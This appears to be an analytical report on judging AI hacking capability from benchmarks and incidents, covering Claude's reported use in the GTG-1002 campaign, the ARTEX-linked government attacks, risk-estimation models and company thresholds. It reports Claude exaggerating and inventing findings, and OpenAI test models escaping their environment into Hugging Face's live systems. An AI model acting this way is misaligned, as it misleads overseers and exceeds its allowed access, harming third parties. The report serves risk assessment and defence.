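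Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based partly on the pace and volume of its requests, which reached several operations a second. Pace and volume measure how active the model was rather than how much of the skill it supplied. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The person accounted for only 3% or 4% of the time, but the approval may have taken more experience than any other part of the job. The estimate also covers only tactical operations, so it presumably leaves out building the attack software.

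Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the hackers had to check what it told them. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. ExploitBench mostly removes this obstacle, because a model can submit an exploit to the grader any number of times and find out immediately whether it works.

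Outside experts have been less impressed than Anthropic. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, cite independent analysts who found the tools unsophisticated and largely open source, and thought the novelty was in the coordination and volume. They also suggest that some AI companies' warnings about their own models could count as "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt", a sales technique. Anthropic also reports that the group relied overwhelmingly on standard tools. Outsiders can't easily check the 80% to 90% estimate because it rests on Anthropic's own logs.

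Few people would have predicted this attack from AISI's scores at the time. The best models of late 2025 completed apprentice-level tasks half the time, and none had finished a simulated company network. But those tests put a model alone against a fixed target. GTG-1002 had people to select targets, approve risky steps and catch the model's mistakes. It could also move on when an organisation proved too difficult, so it needed only a few weak targets among 30.

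### Tests that reached real companies

Some of the clearest evidence about autonomous attacks comes from accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a hacking test and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and believed the test environment was isolated. The models obtained login details and found a previously unknown flaw, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Meta said in August that its AI had also hacked another company.

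The Decoder reported that Hugging Face fended off the attack with considerable effort, while the security company Cisco Talos describes Hugging Face's infrastructure as compromised. Both accounts can be true if the agents got in and Hugging Face then drove them out.

Woodward and Rogoyski see the incident mainly as a failure of containment and reject the claim that the models had "gone rogue". In their view, the models followed OpenAI's instructions to find complex routes through a computer system, and OpenAI failed to enforce any limits.

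The incident is still useful for judging the tests, because OpenAI had the attackers' records and the target was a real company that defended itself. But most published success rates describe one model working on one task, whereas several models took part in this break-in, so it doesn't show how likely any one of them would be to succeed alone.

### Attacks on governments in late 2026

In autumn 2026, several governments reported attacks in which criminals or foreign states had apparently used AI. Some statements about AI's role were much firmer than others.

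| Target | What is public about AI's role | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, detected 22 October | "An AI generated cyber campaign" that used a publicly available tool | A spokesman, citing the Commission's investigation |
| Canada's export-permit system, breach discovered 25 November | AI-enabled tools "appear" to be involved | The foreign minister's statement |
| British pensions and benefits systems, offline from 26 November | AI tools enabled the attack | The prime minister, speaking to a parliamentary committee |
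| The CIA and at least two other American spy agencies, late November | A hacking attempt involved an AI tool called ARTEX | A press report |

The European case has the strongest official confirmation. The spokesman declined to name the tool or the attackers, though, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). Politico reported that the tool was ARTEX. CERT-EU, which protects the EU's institutions, had warned two weeks earlier of similar attacks on the bodies it serves, "highly likely" involving the same tool.

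Canada's government was more cautious. It said that many of the techniques and flaws were well known and that AI helped attackers find and use them faster, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). The government didn't identify the attackers, say whether they had stolen anything, or link the breach to the European and British cases. The details of the British attack and the attempt on the American agencies come from The Irish Times' *Canada latest target in wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026), which reprinted a New York Times report.

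News reports can make the wave of AI-enabled attacks look larger than the evidence supports. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) lists breaches at an American financial-crime agency and at Czech government portals along with the other attacks. It gives no evidence that either involved AI, so neither should be included in a count of AI attacks.

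ARTEX is a scaffold for security testing, not a language model. According to TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools*, its developer released it in July 2026 for authorised tests and later stopped publishing the code, but copies were already circulating. The security company Censys found about 1,500 installations on the internet. Roughly a tenth of these machines also ran at least one tool common in cyberattacks, so many of the others may belong to legitimate testers.

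Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026) explains that users can connect ARTEX to different language models. The attackers' use of ARTEX therefore doesn't show which model they had, and nobody can compare the attack with a test score without knowing the model. Even that wouldn't be enough, because the Commission hasn't disclosed which weakness let the attackers in or how well it had protected those systems.

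### How skilled the attackers were

In a November 2026 notice quoted in Human Events' *EU hit by cyber attack after FBI warning* (2026), the FBI warned that ARTEX enables people "with minimal technical expertise" to run complex operations against many targets. The FBI also reported that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. If this is right, novices are now carrying out attacks that used to require experienced hackers. But Microsoft found that hackers linked to China and North Korea were also using ARTEX, so an attack with it could come from a beginner or a professional team.

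Anthropic made a similar argument about its own models in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop's summary, Anthropic concluded that AI has removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers once held over lone criminals.

Cisco Talos studied chat logs and other files that attackers had left behind and came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what they achieved with AI. One person with little understanding of programming got a model to write software for flooding websites with traffic, but had to keep persuading it to fix the faults. Another used a published exploit to build a system for stealing passwords. Talos judged this person a novice-to-intermediate programmer but an intermediate attacker, and found that the system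 mislabelled flaws and had features that didn't work. Skilled attackers, by contrast, had built highly effective platforms for breaking into systems.

Both collections are selective. WDBO reported that Anthropic acknowledged its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it had identified. Talos saw the logs of people careless enough to leave them behind, so its sample probably overrepresents amateurs. The two conclusions are compatible, because a novice may now be able to attempt an attack that was previously out of reach and still get much less out of the model than an expert would.

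*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a larger study by Anthropic staff, covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Technical skill was part of the score. When they removed it, the correlation between skill and the rest of the score was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the remaining score's variation (0.28² ≈ 0.08).

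That result somewhat supports the view that skill matters less than it used to. But the risk score measures how concerning a case is, not whether the attack worked, so a novice's failed attack on a hospital could score higher than an expert's successful attack on a small shop. Guru and colleagues also chose these accounts because they had enough detail on them, so the sample may favour users who did more with the model.

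They found that the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Most of the accounts still used Claude for preparation, with 69% using it to develop malware and other tools. Only 6.5% used it to move from machine to machine inside a network, which is a central part of AISI's simulated attacks.

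### What incident reports leave out

A single well-documented case proves that an attack is possible, but it can't show how often such attacks succeed, because most failures never become public. Suppose criminals use AI in 1,000 attacks, 20 succeed, and two of the victims publish what happened. The public would also see two successes if there had been only ten attacks and the model were far more dangerous.

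GTG-1002 is a partial exception, because Anthropic could see the attackers' use of Claude and count about 30 targets as well as the handful of break-ins. But it could not see what they did without Claude. Talos watched one attacker switch from a model with safeguards to an uncensored version, which completed the task. When an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, no developer has a record of the successes or the failures.

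Victims have less evidence of whether an attacker used AI. They may find a tool such as ARTEX on a machine, or see commands arriving faster than a person could type, but an ordinary script can also send commands that fast. If an attacker has a model write an exploit in advance and then uses it by hand, the victim may find no trace of AI. Investigators can therefore both overcount and undercount AI attacks.

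Proving that attackers used AI also doesn't prove that they needed it. If 60% of hackers use AI for everyday work, about 60% of attacks will be "AI-assisted" even if AI has no effect on which attacks succeed. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare similar attackers with and without AI, as RAND did in its trial.

Victims also decide what to disclose and when. The European Commission detected the attack against it on 22 October and confirmed it publicly on 19 November, the day Politico broke the story. Governments have good reasons not to describe a weakness before fixing it, but an evaluator would need that description to judge whether the attack was apprentice-level or expert-level work.

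The large collections of incident data don't fill this gap. Verizon classifies breaches with a vocabulary called VERIS, which records who was behind an incident and what they did. VERIS has seven broad types of action, including hacking, malware, and deceiving people, with narrower varieties under each, but these categories don't grade the skill an attack required. Verizon's breach reports of the early 2010s did rate the difficulty of attacks, so at least rough grading is feasible.

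MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, which Guru and colleagues used, has a similar limitation. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, but it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of the medium-risk accounts. It differed from them in having software that linked the techniques into a largely automatic attack, and the catalogue has no entry for that. The risk score does include a judgement of the technical skill of the person behind the account, but this is not a reliable measure of an attack's difficulty, because a novice with a capable model can carry out a hard attack.

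Anthropic could get closer to an answer by drawing a random sample of the accounts it has already banned, asking outside specialists to rate the skill each attempted attack would have required without AI, and publishing how many attempts succeeded at each skill level. The sample would miss attackers whom Anthropic never caught and those who used other models, but it would include failed attacks. Researchers could then compare the results with the same models' scores on AISI's tasks.

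## From test scores to estimates of real risk

A high success rate on expert-level tasks doesn't show how much more damage hackers will do next year. Estimating that requires connecting the score to the number of attackers, the targets they choose and the cost of each successful attack. Most public claims about AI and hacking omit this reasoning, but a few researchers have tried to write it out.

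### Risk as a product of four numbers

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the economic harm from nine kinds of attack, with and without AI. Each estimate multiplies four factors:

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose ten gangs each attempt 20 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $1m. The annual harm is 10 × 20 × 0.05 × $1m = $10m. If AI raises the success rate to 10%, the harm doubles to $20m. If AI also lets each gang attempt 30 attacks a year and draws in five more gangs, the harm is 15 × 30 × 0.10 × $1m = $45m, which is 4.5 times the original total even though no single factor more than doubled.

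Murray and colleagues use logarithms to divide such an increase among the factors, because the logarithms of multiplied factors add up to the logarithm of their product. In this example, the higher success rate accounts for 46% of the increase (ln 2 / ln 4.5), and the extra attempts and extra gangs account for 27% each.

The nine scenarios each combine a type of attacker, a target and a method, and were chosen to be common, realistic, distinct from each other and likely to benefit from AI. They range from an amateur who redirects a company's invoice payments to a state that steals weapons designs. Each attacker has one of five levels of "operational capacity". The lowest level is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, and the third is about ten professionals with up to $1m. Unlike AISI's scale, which uses years of experience, this one takes account of teams and money.

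The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of succeeding at each stage of an attack. The researchers split each attack into stages using the 14 tactics in MITRE's catalogue, and assume that the attacker must succeed at every stage they include. The 5% in the invented example might come from a 25% chance of breaking in, a 50% chance of gaining an administrator's powers, a 50% chance of spreading through the network and an 80% chance of encrypting the data. Overall success doubles to 10% if AI doubles the chance of breaking in, but rises only to 6.25% if AI makes the encryption certain to work.

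### The world without AI

To measure what AI adds, the researchers need a baseline in which attackers get no useful help from it. Their most detailed baseline covers gangs of about ten people who break into smaller companies through a software flaw, copy and encrypt the data, and demand a ransom. The low and high values are the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Factor | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
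| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of technical success | – | 6.4% | – |
| Average ransom paid per success | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per success | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5m |

Multiplying the most likely values gives an annual harm of about $102m, before accounting for any effect of AI. If the ranges for gangs, attempts and costs are independent and the 6.4% is exact, a rough calculation gives a range of about $7m to $600m.

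The number of gangs shows why the range is so wide. Murray and colleagues assumed that about 700 criminal groups rent ransomware from its makers, that 200 of these are ten-person teams, and that 40% of the teams target companies of the right size. Survey figures suggested that 40% of those teams both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about nine gangs, which they rounded to ten.

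The number of attempts depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. One published count puts ransomware attempts in 2022 at 493 million, or about 160,000 per criminal, using the researchers' estimate of the number of criminals. That count probably includes automatic scans for weak machines. The researchers counted only attacks that at least try to exploit a flaw, and settled on 200 a year per criminal after one method gave 150 and another 350. Combining their 6.4% success rate with the larger count would give an absurdly high estimate of harm.

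They also checked their results against a published figure for total ransoms. At these values, each gang member would bring in about $210,000 in ransoms a year before costs. If every ransomware criminal earned the same, the worldwide total would be about $600m, close to the published $813m for 2024. This makes a tenfold error in the ransom income less likely, but the comparison doesn't test the recovery costs, which make up four-fifths of the harm.

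### From a benchmark to a change in risk

The researchers used benchmark scores as evidence of how much AI changes each factor in the calculation. They considered 24 benchmarks and chose *Cybench* and BountyBench, which contains real vulnerabilities that companies had paid bounties for. They matched each factor to one of the two. For example, they used BountyBench for the chance of breaking in and the number of gangs, and *Cybench* for the chance of spreading through a network.

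Some of the matches are weak. Neither benchmark tests negotiation, so the researchers used *Cybench* to estimate the chance that a victim pays, reasoning that its cryptography problems give some indication of how well a gang could encrypt the data. They acknowledge that neither benchmark is ideal for this.

The calculation then describes an AI model by the hardest task it can solve and assumes that it can solve every easier one. The researchers ranked the Cybench problems by first-solve time, a measure of human difficulty. BountyBench has no such times, so they had a language model rank its 47 tasks in four ways, combined the rankings and had an expert check some of them.

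Real models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The researchers' best BountyBench result was for an OpenAI system that found the flaws in tasks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, numbered from easiest to hardest. They added these ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks sum to no more than 113. The first 14 ranks sum to 105, so they treated the system as able to solve tasks 1 to 14, although it had failed 12 of those and solved three harder ones. The assumption that a system solves easier tasks before harder ones suits people better than models, and it affects every later number.

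Expert estimates link the tasks to risk. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each of ten factors and five benchmark tasks, an expert imagined an AI able to solve every task up to that one. The expert then gave a best guess for the factor, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. After a group discussion, the experts revised their answers. A simulation then repeatedly drew values from one expert's ranges at a time, so its results reflect both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts.

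This took so much of the experts' time that the researchers did it only for the attacks on smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The language model's estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the human experts' on average, where both had given estimates. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the language model's.

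Nobody can check which estimates are closer to the truth, because no data directly link a benchmark score to a change in the number of gangs or their success rate. Even the lower estimates are very uncertain. The simulated experts put the most likely number of gangs at 12 (range 4 to 58) with the best AI of late 2025, and at 18 (range 5 to 64) with an AI that solved the hardest tasks they considered, an increase far smaller than the width of either range.

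Murray and colleagues found that AI increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The fall is at least partly an artefact, because the language model gave narrower ranges than the baseline and so removed some of the most expensive possibilities. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they hope that published estimates will let experts see where they disagree. That aim is realistic, since two people who argue over whether a model is "dangerous" may find that they agree about the break-in and disagree only about how many new gangs will form.

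Three simplifications affect all the results:

- The attackers have full access to the AI, without safeguards.
- Defenders don't improve. If AI raised the success rate in the invented scenario from 5% to 10% and better defences then halved it, the harm would be back at $10m.
- The result is an average. Ten attacks that cost $1m each and a 1% chance of one that costs $1bn both average $10m a year, but a government would prepare for them very differently.

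The risk estimate also has a maximum, which a model reaches once it solves the hardest task on the list. Any stronger model gets the same estimate, and current models already solve most of *Cybench*.

### Which stage becomes cheaper

Rodriguez and colleagues ask whether AI makes the expensive stages of an attack cheaper, rather than estimating the total harm. They argue that cost has kept many people from attempting advanced attacks. Finding an unknown flaw, for instance, can take specialists months. If AI could do most of that work, attackers with less money and skill could attempt attacks that only well-funded groups could manage before.

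"A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI" proposes tracking how difficult cyberattacks are to carry out, using a set of typical attacks drawn from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in hacking. For each stage of an attack, an analyst assesses how much time, effort and knowledge it requires and how hard it is to repeat on a large scale. The analyst then tests AI models on the bottlenecks, the stages that attackers find hardest.

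An invented attack shows why the bottleneck matters:

| Stage | Cost without AI | If AI makes research 90% cheaper | If AI makes finding flaws 90% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research the target | $5,000 | $500 | $5,000 |
| Find an unknown flaw | $70,000 | $70,000 | $7,000 |
| Write the exploit | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Move through the network | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $95,500 | $37,000 |

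If a gang has a 5% chance of a $1m ransom, each attempt brings in an average of $50,000 before costs. The attack loses money without AI, and still does if AI makes only the research cheaper. If AI makes finding the flaw cheaper, the gang makes an average profit of $13,000 and has a reason to attack.

AISI's skill levels mainly measure the knowledge a task requires, and time horizons measure how many hours it takes a person. Neither measures how easily an attacker can repeat the work against thousands of targets. A score also has to be tied to a particular stage of an attack before it can help defenders plan. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that a company can't tell from a high score in reverse engineering whether to buy different security software or change how it responds to break-ins.

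The cost argument requires fewer guesses than a full estimate of harm, because it doesn't depend on knowing how many gangs there are. But we can't use it to predict how many people will act on a lower price, and it applies best to criminals who want a profit. A state that urgently wants a rival's weapons designs may pay $100,000 as readily as $37,000.

### Human skill in company thresholds

AI companies have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone can settle these estimates. Most large developers have published a framework with thresholds, which are points at which they will add safeguards or restrict a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, distinguishes four kinds:

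- Compute thresholds set a limit on the computing power used in training. They are the easiest to measure, but more computing power doesn't always mean more risk.
- Capability thresholds describe something a model can do.
- Outcome thresholds describe a harmful event that a model could help bring about.
- Risk thresholds set an unacceptable likelihood or amount of harm. They come closest to what people care about and are the hardest to apply reliably.

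Capability thresholds are the most common type of threshold for hacking. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies largely agree on two concerns: that a model could significantly help people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and that it could carry out whole attacks by itself.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, collected the definitions that companies had published by January 2026. Four of them show how differently companies treat human skill:

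| Threshold | What the model can do | The human's part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations | Not specified |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | None in the first case, a broad goal in the second |
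| Amazon, Critical | Help find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | A user with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of hacking |
| Microsoft, High | Help create and conduct highly disruptive attacks | A user of low to medium skill |

Amazon and Microsoft specify the skill of the person using the model, whereas AISI's levels describe the skill a person would need to do a task without the model. An AISI score therefore can't directly show whether a model has crossed Amazon's threshold. A trial with people, such as RAND's, is closer to what Amazon's wording requires. The two measures converge once a model can do a whole task alone.

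OpenAI's definitions depend on the target's defences rather than anyone's experience. Even a perfect score on expert-level CTFs wouldn't show that a model meets them, because those tasks don't involve hardened systems in real use.

The wording leaves companies a lot of discretion. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that "significant" help and "state of the art" security have no agreed meaning. It also lists the relationship between test performance and risk as an open question. Jackson and colleagues are more critical, arguing that many thresholds rely solely on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have little empirical support.

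### What a graded score adds to the decision

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators must be able to measure a capability threshold without great difficulty, that the threshold must correspond closely to the threat, and that experts must be able to agree afterwards on whether a model has crossed it.

A human-graded suite can have the first and third properties. A company could write "solves at least half of the expert-level tasks with 50 million tokens per attempt" into its policy, and the results would leave little to dispute. For the same reason, Gekker and colleagues prefer capability thresholds to risk thresholds. The tenfold gap between human and simulated experts in Murray and colleagues' study supports this preference, because a company that used a risk threshold could choose whichever estimate kept its model below the limit.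 But Murray and colleagues fairly object that capability thresholds can't show how much a safeguard reduces the risk or whether the reduction is enough.

Graded suites are weakest on the second property. Gekker and colleagues imagine an official who worries that software developers at a power station or waterworks could use AI to attack the plant from the inside. These developers already know how to program and are familiar with the site, so help with either adds little. But they lack the ability to move from machine to machine without being noticed. A model could become much better at cryptography and raise its expert-level score without changing this threat.

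A score can still change how likely it is that a model has crossed a threshold. Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, which combine different kinds of evidence and revise the estimate as more arrives. The simplest version has one piece of evidence. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is over the threshold. Of models over the threshold, 90% would get a high score on the graded tasks, and so would 30% of models below it. A high score raises the probability to

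0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%,

and a low score reduces it to about 3%. With these invented numbers, a high score is a reason to run slower and more realistic tests, and a low one may be enough to skip them. This is a sensible job for a graded suite until it saturates.

### The case for the human scale

The strongest argument for skill levels is still that people outside the field can understand them. The scale is also more reliable for tracking trends than for measuring absolute levels, because if every label is one level too high, the measured rate of improvement on the same tasks stays the same.

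The test results also come early enough to serve as a warning. A company that reacted to AISI's apprentice-level result in December 2025 had four months to patch its systems before Mythos Preview's expert-level result. By comparison, the expert survey behind the dollar estimates took weeks or months for a single scenario.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that technical skill is only part of what makes an attack succeed. Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate ten factors, five of which are technical stages of the break-in. The others are the number of gangs, the number of attacks they attempt, the chance that the victim pays, the ransom and the recovery cost. Some experts thought that the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation isn't technical. The LockBit group, for instance, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. More attacks may also attract the police,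 and a larger demand may put the victim out of business.

Defenders of the scale can reply that some criminals already have everything except the technical skill. The same group of experts described finding flaws and writing exploits as the most time-consuming parts of an attack, and thought AI could greatly reduce that work. Given the objection, a score can't be converted directly into an amount of harm, but it can still be a good reason to revise the estimate for one stage of an attack.

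Another objection is that the score measures the model and its tools together. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which the same model's pass rate ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the software around it. The usual reply is that tests with simple tools understate what a determined attacker could achieve. If a model can solve expert-level tasks with simple tools, better ones would only increase the concern.

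That reply works when the score is high, but when the score is low, the same fact makes the result less reassuring. In the Bayesian example, suppose that with a plain scaffold only 60% of the models over the threshold score high, instead of 90%. A model with a low score then has a 12.5% chance of being over the threshold, about four times as much as before. A company that wants to use a low score to justify a release therefore has to put serious effort into the scaffold first.

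The label "expert-level" can also lead people to overestimate the harm. In the invented ransomware scenario, someone who took it to mean that every amateur now had expert help might raise their estimate of the number of gangs from 10 to 1,000, and of the annual harm from $10m to $1bn. But if the tasks tested only breaking in, the score might justify doubling the estimated chance of success at that stage, which would put the annual harm at $20m.

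AISI cautions that its tasks test skills in isolation, but that caveat is hard to fit in a headline. Evaluators could help readers notice this limit by publishing a sample task with each level and listing the skills that the suite doesn't test, such as choosing a target, avoiding detection and collecting the money.
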